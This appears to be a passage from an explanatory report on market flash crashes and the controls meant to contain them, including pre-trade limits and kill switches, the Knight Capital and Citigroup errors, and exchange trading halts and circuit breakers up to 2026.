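Large sales moved markets long before high-frequency trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 sale with several earlier cases, including the crash of 1987, when "portfolio insurers" sold futures and shares in bulk. Their strategy was to sell more as prices fell, to limit a fund's losses. Any rule like that creates feedback, because each sale lowers the price and the lower price triggers another sale. Stop orders and firms' loss limits have the same effect.

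A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose something pushes the price down by d%, and each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of b%. The first fall then causes a second one of b × d, which causes a third of b² × d, and so on. If b is less than 1, the falls get smaller and their total is

d + bd + b²d + b³d + … = d / (1 − b).

If b is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before and the total has no limit. The table shows what happens after a first fall of 1%.

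| b | Total after two falls | Total after three falls | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 2.44% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 2.71% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1.95% | 2.85% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 2.1% | 3.31% | No limit |

The early falls look much the same in every row, so someone watching the price would have trouble telling a 5% crash from a 20% one until it was well under way. Small changes in b also have a large effect on the final fall when b is close to 1. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the fall from 2% to 2.5%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the fall.

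The value of b depends on how much selling a 1% fall triggers and how far that selling moves the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers the sale of 2,000 contracts, and the order book is deep enough that this lowers the price by only another 0.2%. Then b is 0.2, and the initial 1% fall grows to 1.25% and stops. If four fifths of the bids disappear, selling the same 2,000 contracts might lower the price by 1%. Then b is 1 and the decline doesn't stop, even though the sellers are behaving as before. This is why the withdrawal of buyers on 6 May was so dangerous, and why a pause that lets bids build up again can end a crash even if no sellers leave.

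The model keeps b fixed, whereas in a real crash b changes from second to second. It has no investors who buy because the price looks cheap, so it can't produce a recovery. It also ignores time and doesn't allow for sellers eventually running out of things to sell. Adding up percentages is only an approximation when the falls are large.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a related number from real trading. They used 24 million changes in the E-mini's price between 1998 and 2010 to estimate n, the average number of further changes that each change directly triggered. One change caused by outside news leads to n / (1 − n) more in total, by the same addition as above. Their estimate of n was around 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On 6 May 2010 it rose from 0.72 to 0.95, which raised the number of further price changes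 triggered by each outside event from about 2.6 to 19.

They compared this with 27 April 2010, when a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a similar price fall on similarly heavy trading. That day n stayed at its usual level, as one would expect if news was driving the market. The comparison supports the view that the flash crash fed on itself. However, n counts price changes regardless of size, so we can't use 0.95 as the value of b. The method also assumes that outside events arrive at a steady rate within each period of 10 to 30 minutes, so a burst of orders from one large seller could be mistaken for feedback.

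### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, with no news to explain it. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so this was a flash crash in reverse. A joint report by five US public bodies found no single cause. The number of waiting orders had fallen before the move. Some dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly stopped quoting one of them, while fast trading firms kept trading.

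Sterling fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London, when few people trade the currency. It soon regained much of the loss. An inquiry by central banks, which the Bank for International Settlements published in 2017, again found several causes. To stay hedged, banks that had sold options on sterling had to sell more of the currency as it fell. Stop orders added to the selling. This is the feedback in the model, and b was large because there were so few buyers at that hour.

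In all three events, the order book was thin beforehand, the firms that normally supply liquidity withdrew at the same time, and the price largely recovered once they returned. Neither of the later inquiries traced the move to a program built to disrupt the market. They also found no equivalent of the 75,000-contract sale, so a flash crash doesn't need one huge seller.

Pauses worked better in some crashes than in others. CME also paused trading in sterling futures in 2016, but the much larger market for sterling itself stayed open. Some firms there used the futures price to set their quotes, and when the pause made that price unavailable, they stopped quoting too.

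## Order limits and kill switches inside trading firms

A bad order is easiest to stop before the firm sends it, because nobody has traded with it yet. Brokers and trading firms check orders automatically before sending them, and staff monitor the trading that follows. If something still goes wrong, they can use a kill switch, which cancels a trading system's waiting orders and blocks new ones.

### Checks before an order leaves

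Pre-trade limits are rules that a firm's computers apply to each order on its way to an exchange.

| Limit on | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Price | An order to buy far above the current price or sell far below it | A mistaken order at a normal price |
| Size | A single order for too many shares or too much money | Many small orders |
| Credit or capital | Any order that would take a customer's or the firm's total over a set amount | Errors below that amount |
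| Message rate | Orders, changes and cancellations sent too quickly | A slow error |
| Repetition | More orders from a strategy that has already run a set number of times | A single large error |

The limit on the total is the most useful one when a program repeats a small mistake. Suppose a program is selling the pension fund's 100,000 shares at $50 in orders of 400, but a fault stops it from counting what it has sold. Each order is worth $20,000 and has a normal price, so it passes the price and size checks. If the program sends ten orders a second, it would probably pass the message limit too. If the broker has capped the fund's total orders at $6 million, its computers will reject everything after the 300th order, which the program reaches in 30 seconds. The fund will have sold 20,000 shares too many. Without the cap, the program could sell 10.8 million shares in 45 minutes if it found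 enough buyers.

Firms set some limits as hard blocks, which reject the order, and others as soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can override. They also have to place the last check after the last program that can create or change an order, because a check can't catch an error that arises after the order has passed it.

### Monitoring and the kill switch

Some faults only become visible once trading has started. The main EU rules on monitoring for them are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Both the trader in charge of a program and risk staff who don't report to that trader must monitor it in real time. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. That is quick for a person, but a trading program can react in microseconds.

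RTS 6 also requires every firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must be able to tell which program, trader or client each order came from. Otherwise it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program.

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders but doesn't reverse its trades. If a faulty program has bought 80,000 unwanted shares at $50, the firm still owns $4 million of stock after using the switch, and will lose $80,000 if the price falls by 2%. Someone has to decide whether to sell, and selling quickly may push the price down further. If the program was also placing the firm's hedges, switching it off stops those too. RTS 6 therefore requires separate plans for managing open positions. It also requires firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market, which is harder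 if many firms do so at once, as in May 2010.

A person or an automated control also has to recognise the fault before a kill switch can help. RTS 6 partly automates this step through its limit on repetition, which disables a trading system after a set number of runs until a designated employee turns it back on. In most other cases, a person has to notice the problem and be willing to stop a system that may be making money.

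If the firm fails to act, EU exchanges must be able to suspend its access and use their own kill switch, under a provision reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation.

### Who must hold the controls

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker with access to an exchange must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

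RTS 6 lists specific controls, including a kill switch, which the US rule doesn't mention. The US rule also doesn't apply to futures, so it wouldn't cover a repeat of the 2010 E-mini sale. Under both sets of rules, each firm chooses its own limits in dollars or shares.

Both rules require the broker to control the limits on its clients' trading. The US rule calls for "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), this means that only the broker can change a customer's limit during the day. The broker may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer. Under RTS 6, a client's orders must always pass through the broker's own checks, even if the client has already checked them.

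These limits are best kept outside the client's program, because a fault in the program could disable any limit built into it, and a client who wants to trade more has a motive to loosen the limit. The broker is also responsible for orders sent under its name. Separate limits work the same way whether the program has a bug or its owner is cheating, as long as neither the program nor its owner can change them.

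This separation is weaker when a broker runs the trading program itself, because the same firm then controls both the program and the limits. That was the case in both failures below.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Around 2010, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, commissioned a paper that warned about brokers with inadequate real-time controls. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's own controls failed in 2012.

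Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm was updating it for a new NYSE service for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg used a count of traded shares to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counting code in 2005 and had not tested the function again.

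In late July 2012, a Knight technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to run Power Peg. It kept sending small orders for customers whose orders were already complete, because it didn't receive that information from the part of Knight's software that had recorded it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The trades came at around 1,500 a second and averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably not have stopped them.

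Most of Knight's other controls checked orders before they reached the faulty program, so they couldn't catch what it sent out. The program had its own price limit, but this didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

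Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or produce automatic alerts, and heavy trading made its figures late and inaccurate. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

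By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the error in roughly one second.

Knight's technology team tried to find the cause while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The team could have disconnected the program without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

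Most of the trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The fault also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half of the trading in them. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

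Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. It even had the right kind of control in one trading group, where some strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

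### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader checked the size in a field that should have shown the basket's value. But the price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

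A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could and did override together without reading them. One of these compared the whole basket with a $100 million limit, but it couldn't display the total because market data was missing. Missing data had therefore undermined two checks on the same mistake. A final box correctly showed that $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

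The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop orders before they reach the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
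| Orders remain available until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. It would have sold much more if the trader had not chosen a volume-weighted execution algorithm, which spread the orders over the rest of the day. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

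Two teams were supposed to be monitoring orders. The first was short of staff and had passed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. It called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, the second team emailed the desk covering for the first team, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

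The trader found the mistake at 9:07, after noticing an unexpected position on a separate risk screen. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and wasn't complete until 9:10:30. At the average pace of the sale, Citigroup would have sold roughly another $300 million in that time. It lost $48 million on the error, and the two UK regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

### Automatic limits and human attention

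At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped or suspended 94% of the basket by value. Most of the suspensions came from limits on message rates, which caught many orders that had passed the size checks. The hundreds of warnings and alerts did little. Knight's emails and monitoring screen also failed, because they depended on someone noticing them and acting quickly.

More alerts would probably not have helped, because a list of 711 warnings is harder to use than one message that the basket is thousands of times too large. Speed wasn't the main problem either. If Knight had received an alert five seconds into the fault and stopped the program at once, its unwanted positions would have been about $12 million instead of $6.65 billion, assuming they grew at a steady rate.

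However, automatic limits depend on people to install and review them. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. During the error, the system suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had never added it in London. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped the whole basket.

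In a volatile market, a tight limit such as a 5% threshold can suspend orders that clients want to complete. But loose limits can let very large mistakes through. Eleven days after its 2022 error, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would pass that limit, although it is almost three times the amount Citigroup sold in the error. Such an order would still face other checks, including a new hard limit of $250 million for each stock, down from $2 billion.

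People may also work around a limit after it has correctly stopped an order. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order. Citigroup's staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, but didn't see in time that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. Citigroup bought two million shares with no sale to offset them, pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million.

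### Rules and enforcement since 2025

Firms' controls appear to have improved. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade limits. Many applied them at the firm's own gateway, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten firms is a small sample, and the review relied heavily on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents.

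A less positive EU-wide review followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, evidently the one that coincided with Citigroup's error. ESMA (2026) reported that most firms had pre-trade controls but that practices were "not always robust". In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance that isn't binding but addresses several of the problems at Citigroup. Under the guidance, hard blocks are compulsory, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as one. Traders shouldn't split a blocked order into smaller pieces to get around a limit, and overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

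Nasdaq Texas, a US stock exchange, recently censured a broker for similar weaknesses, according to *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The broker's price limit for shares above $50 was 5%, but the exchange's guideline for a clearly mistaken trade was 3%, so the broker could send an order that the exchange would regard as an obvious error. The firm's predecessor had also failed to apply the price limit when clients changed their orders electronically. The broker had no system for reviewing the soft blocks that its traders overrode.

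ESMA's guidance also covers trading programs that use AI. A firm must test a program again after a material change, but a program that learns from new data may change through many small adjustments, none of which seems large enough to require a test. Firms should watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change. If another company supplies the program, the trading firm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The trading firm must also be able to explain how AI affects the program's decisions, which may be difficult for the many firms that don't understand their suppliers' systems in depth.

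## Price limits and trading halts at exchanges

A firm's own limits can stop only that firm's trading. If those limits fail, or if many firms sell at once, exchanges can stop trading for everyone. US stock exchanges have two automatic ways to do this. Limit Up-Limit Down pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast. The market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in every stock when the market falls too far in one day.

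Either kind of halt can take effect without anyone approving it at the time. People exercise control before a halt, when they write the rule, and after it, when they decide what to bid and offer as trading resumes.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The exchanges designed Limit Up-Limit Down after the flash crash of May 2010, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. The full rules are in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). In outline, they work like this:

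1. A central data processor averages the prices of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. This average is the reference price. The processor replaces it only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each reference price for at least 30 seconds.
2. The processor sets a band above and below the reference price. The bands are 5% away for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% away for most other stocks. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands.
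3. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues, but not below the band. The same happens if the highest bid rises to the upper band.
4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders waiting at the band within 15 seconds, the limit state ends and the processor calculates new bands.
5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies to every trading venue. Bids and offers can still appear on screen, but nobody can trade.
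6. The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price.

The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and they double for large companies during the last 25 minutes of the day.

Suppose the pension fund's stock has averaged $50.00 over the last five minutes, which puts the bands at $47.50 and $52.50. The market makers have left, and the fund's sale of 100,000 shares uses up every remaining bid down to $48.00. This 4% fall is within the bands, so it doesn't trigger a halt. Another investor then offers 10,000 shares at $47.00. The exchange can't display an offer below the lower band, so it reprices the order to $47.50, and the stock enters a limit state. Buyers take 6,000 of the shares in the next 15 seconds. The other 4,000 are still unsold, so the listing exchange pauses trading in the stock.

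During the pause, new buyers see the low price and send in bids. The exchange then looks for the price at which the most shares can trade.

| Possible price | Shares bid for at this price or higher | Shares offered at this price or lower | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49.00 | 15,000 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| $48.50 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 |
| $48.00 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $47.50 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

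The stock reopens at $48.00, with new bands at $45.60 and $50.40. The 15-second limit state is long enough for a trading program to respond but too short for most people to understand what is happening. The five-minute pause gives people time to check the news and decide whether to switch a program off.

Because the reference price follows the market, these rules limit how fast a stock can fall, but not how far. If a stock loses 1% a minute and trades at a steady rate, its five-minute average is about 2.5% above the current price. The delay in updating the reference price can widen that gap by about one percentage point. The stock therefore stays inside a 5% band, and it could lose 45% of its value in an hour without triggering a trading pause.

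Most limit states end quickly. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of them in 2025 but only 10,763 pauses, or about 43 each trading day. Both numbers rose by more than a fifth from 2024. The thousand or so largest companies together had less than one pause a day, so a typical pause affects a small company whose shares few people trade. The exchanges' committee concluded that the bands didn't need to change. The low number of pauses suggests that 15 seconds is usually enough for the orders at the band to clear, though we can't tell how many price falls would have continued without a band.

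Changing the rules is slow and involves many people. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the plan, and the SEC must approve every amendment. It sometimes refuses, as it did with a proposed change in September 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024).

### The market-wide circuit breaker

US regulators and exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. The current version dates from 2013 and compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. The table gives the trigger levels for a previous close of 5,000.

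| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 4,650 | All stocks halt for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 4,350 | All stocks halt for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,000 | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each cause only one halt a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers and falls 7% again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%. After each 15-minute halt, the listing exchanges reopen their stocks with auctions.

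No US market has yet reached Level 3 under these rules, but exchanges have planned for it. In January 2020, Nasdaq proposed new terms for resuming trading after a Level 3 closure, and the SEC approved them after receiving no comment letters, according to the Federal Register.

This breaker measures how far the market has fallen since the previous day's close, so a slow decline can trigger it even if no individual stock is paused. However, it isn't triggered when a single company's shares collapse while the rest of the market is steady.

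### 24 August 2015

Both mechanisms were severely tested on the morning of 24 August 2015, after several days of falling share prices around the world. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price. These figures come from a study by SEC staff, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the study's summary.

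Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading in 471 securities 1,278 times that day. Exchange-traded products, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs) like SPY, accounted for 1,058 of the pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The 327 products affected averaged more than three pauses each. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, the head of the SEC told an advisory committee that some of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs normally prevent this by buying the fund and selling its holdings, but that morning many of the holdings had not yet opened on NYSE. NYSE staff open some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. Other venues were trading the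 unopened stocks, but the main auctions had not yet set a price for them. An arbitrageur who couldn't sell two fifths of a fund's holdings, or be sure what they were worth, would take a large risk by buying the fund.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared the top and bottom quarters of 926 ETFs on several measures to find what distinguished the funds that paused. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds whose order books had thinned the most were five times as likely to pause as those with the least thinning. The biggest difference was between funds that normally followed the S&P 500 most closely and those that followed it least closely, with the first group 21 times as likely to pause. Investors who want to leave the US market quickly tend to sell funds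 that follow the index closely. These are correlations from one morning, but they match the combination of heavy selling and missing buyers in 2010.

Some large falls also did not trigger a pause. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below their previous close soon after opening, and trading paused in only one of the six. At that time the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and they were based on the opening price, which was already low.

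The market-wide circuit breaker, which is based on the S&P 500, did not trigger, although SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell by more than 7%. The index's publisher used prices from each stock's home exchange, so until NYSE opened a stock, the index included its closing price from Friday. The published index therefore fell only 5.2%, while SPY's holdings were down 8% at the latest prices from all venues. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold and halted trading. A halt might not have helped, because it would have lasted from 9:35 to 9:50, and prices were rising by 9:40. Still, the episode shows that an automatic halt depends on the data it uses, much as Citigroup's checks did when its price feed failed.

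The exchanges later stopped doubling the bands at the open, and in 2016 they corrected a problem with the first reference price of the day. If a stock had no trade in its opening auction, the processor used to take the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, according to an NYSE fact sheet. If a stock had closed at $29 and opened with a bid of $18 and an offer of $30, the midpoint was $24, so even a 20% band ended at $28.80. A buyer willing to pay the previous day's price could then set off a pause. The processor now uses the previous close when the opening auction produces no trade. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* reports that pauses fell by more than 75% after the change. The old rule, rather than real turmoil, had evidently caused many of the earlier pauses.

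### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on its first trading day of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On that first day, 4 January, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m., and the loss reached 7% within about seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes later. The market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. That evening the authorities suspended the breaker, which had been in force for four trading days.

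The China Securities Regulatory Commission said that the circuit breaker had made the falls worse, because some investors hurried to trade as the index approached a threshold, but that it wasn't the main cause. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, since the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The US breaker started four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. All four halts were at Level 1.

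| Date | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index didn't fall 13% on any of the four days, so trading resumed after 15 minutes each time and continued until the normal close. On three of the days, the market ended lower than when the halt began. The halts may still have succeeded, because investors had good reason to think companies had lost value, and a halt shouldn't prevent prices from reflecting bad news. The exchanges and trading firms in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and the group had no similar market without a breaker for comparison.

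The thresholds may explain much of the difference in outcomes. In China, the index had to fall only two more percentage points after the first halt to close the market for the day. In the United States, the index had to fall six more points to trigger even a second 15-minute halt. Chinese investors also couldn't sell shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought after the first halt had to hold the shares overnight.

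### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator was describing what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near and so make the halt more likely.

Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and an investor needs to sell today. The investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the index's loss will reach 7% and trigger a halt, and expects prices to be 3% lower after it. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.9%, so it makes sense to sell now, even slightly below the current price. If enough investors reason this way, their sales might push the index's loss to 6.5%. Others may then put the chance of a halt at 60%, which doubles the expected cost of waiting to 1.8% and gives them more reason to sell. Selling leads to more selling, as in a flash crash, but here the rule meant to stop the fall contributes to it.

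Subrahmanyam (1994) formalized this idea in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, which shows that traders may place their orders earlier when they fear being unable to trade later. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result through a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. That leaves the more pessimistic investors to set the price near the threshold. The breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile close to the threshold, and raises the chance of reaching it.

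The opposite is also plausible, because sellers may hurry less if they know that a halt will interrupt a panic, and bargain hunters may start to buy before the market stops.

The question is hard to settle with data, because a price near a threshold is usually already falling fast and might have kept falling just as fast without the threshold. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, used detailed data from Taiwan, where no stock could move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they neared the lower one. This gives little support to the fear that halts deepen crashes.

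Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied 27 October 1997, the only day before 2020 when US exchanges used their market-wide breaker. Trading stopped for 30 minutes in the afternoon, and less than half an hour after it resumed, a further fall in prices triggered an early close. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders had hurried to trade before the closure. As in China in 2016, the second threshold was not far below the first, and traders who waited risked being unable to trade once the market closed early.

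A better test compares the same asset under different limits. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) did this with futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traded in Osaka under strict limits and in Singapore under looser ones. If the Osaka limit pulled prices toward it, futures should have become cheaper there than in Singapore as the lower limit approached. They found no such gap, though some trading moved to Singapore. Investors in US shares can't switch to another exchange during a market-wide halt, so the result may not apply to those halts.

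The US halts of 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect. Trading stopped about a second after the opening on 16 March and within six minutes on 9 and 12 March, so most of the fall on those days reflected decisions that investors had made before the market opened. Traders had hours to watch the market approach the threshold only on 18 March.

The evidence suggests that a magnet effect is most likely when two thresholds are close together and the second closes the market for a long time. The case against well-spaced thresholds with short halts is much weaker. But pauses can cause other problems. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that US stocks had more volatile prices and wider gaps between bids and offers after a pause, although the pause helped traders find a new price.

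### Halts in 2025 and 2026

The US market-wide circuit breaker did not trip in April 2025, when new US tariffs caused heavy selling around the world. The S&P 500 fell 6.0% on 4 April, one percentage point short of the 7% drop that triggers a Level 1 halt.

South Korea used its market-wide circuit breaker repeatedly in 2026. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the exchange halts trading when an index has been down more than 8% for over a minute. The halt lasts 20 minutes and is followed by a ten-minute auction. A 15% fall triggers the same halt and auction, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

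The halt on 26 June was the year's fifth, according to the Korea Times, and the one on 13 July was the seventh, according to the newspaper's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). More halts followed on 28 and 29 July. On 15 October the exchange halted trading on both the main market and the smaller Kosdaq, according to *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026).

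Most of these falls had identifiable causes. On 13 July investors were reacting to fighting between the United States and Iran. On 29 July, one day after the previous halt, they sold chip makers' shares because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off, according to the Korea Times. A 20-minute halt can help when buyers have briefly disappeared, but it gives investors no reason to value chip makers more highly.

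Korea also has a milder measure aimed at algorithms. When futures prices move sharply, the exchange can activate a "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading while other orders continue. On 28 July it activated sidecars in both markets early in the session. This may have slowed the decline, but the main index still reached the 8% threshold later that morning, triggering a trading halt.

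### Trading through the night

At 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, major US exchanges began trading shares overnight. They now open for 23 hours a day from Sunday evening to Friday evening, with an hour's break at 8 p.m., according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, which made up 0.8% of US trading by value in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

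Liquidity is poor at night. Randall (2026), in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*, reports that the gap between bids and offers for S&P 500 companies is about 3.1 times as wide as during the day. The exchanges therefore accept only limit orders at night, which state the worst price the trader will take. This excludes orders with no price limit, through which some shares were sold for a penny in 2010.

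The market-wide breaker and the moving bands of Limit Up-Limit Down apply only during the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In August, the SEC approved a simpler system for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The listing exchange takes each stock's official close and its last sale price as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower band 20% below the lower of the two and the upper band 20% above the higher, and the bands stay fixed all night.

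If a stock closes at $50 and drops to $45 by 7:45 p.m. after bad news, its price bands are $36 and $60. It can then fall within seconds to $36, 28% below its closing price, without leaving the bands. During the day, a large company's stock would enter a limit state after a 5% drop.

The protection is weaker still for cheap shares. For any stock that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price, so the 20% figure applies only to shares worth $15 or more. A $10 stock can fall 30%, and a $2 stock has no lower limit because its lower band would be below zero.

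When a stock reaches a price band at night, exchanges reject orders beyond the band and trading continues inside it, without the automatic pause that would occur during the day. Staff at the listing exchange may halt the stock, but it then can't reopen until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. The exchanges chose this approach because they expect too few traders at night for a reopening auction to work. Stopping trading at night may therefore depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to halt the stock for the rest of the session.

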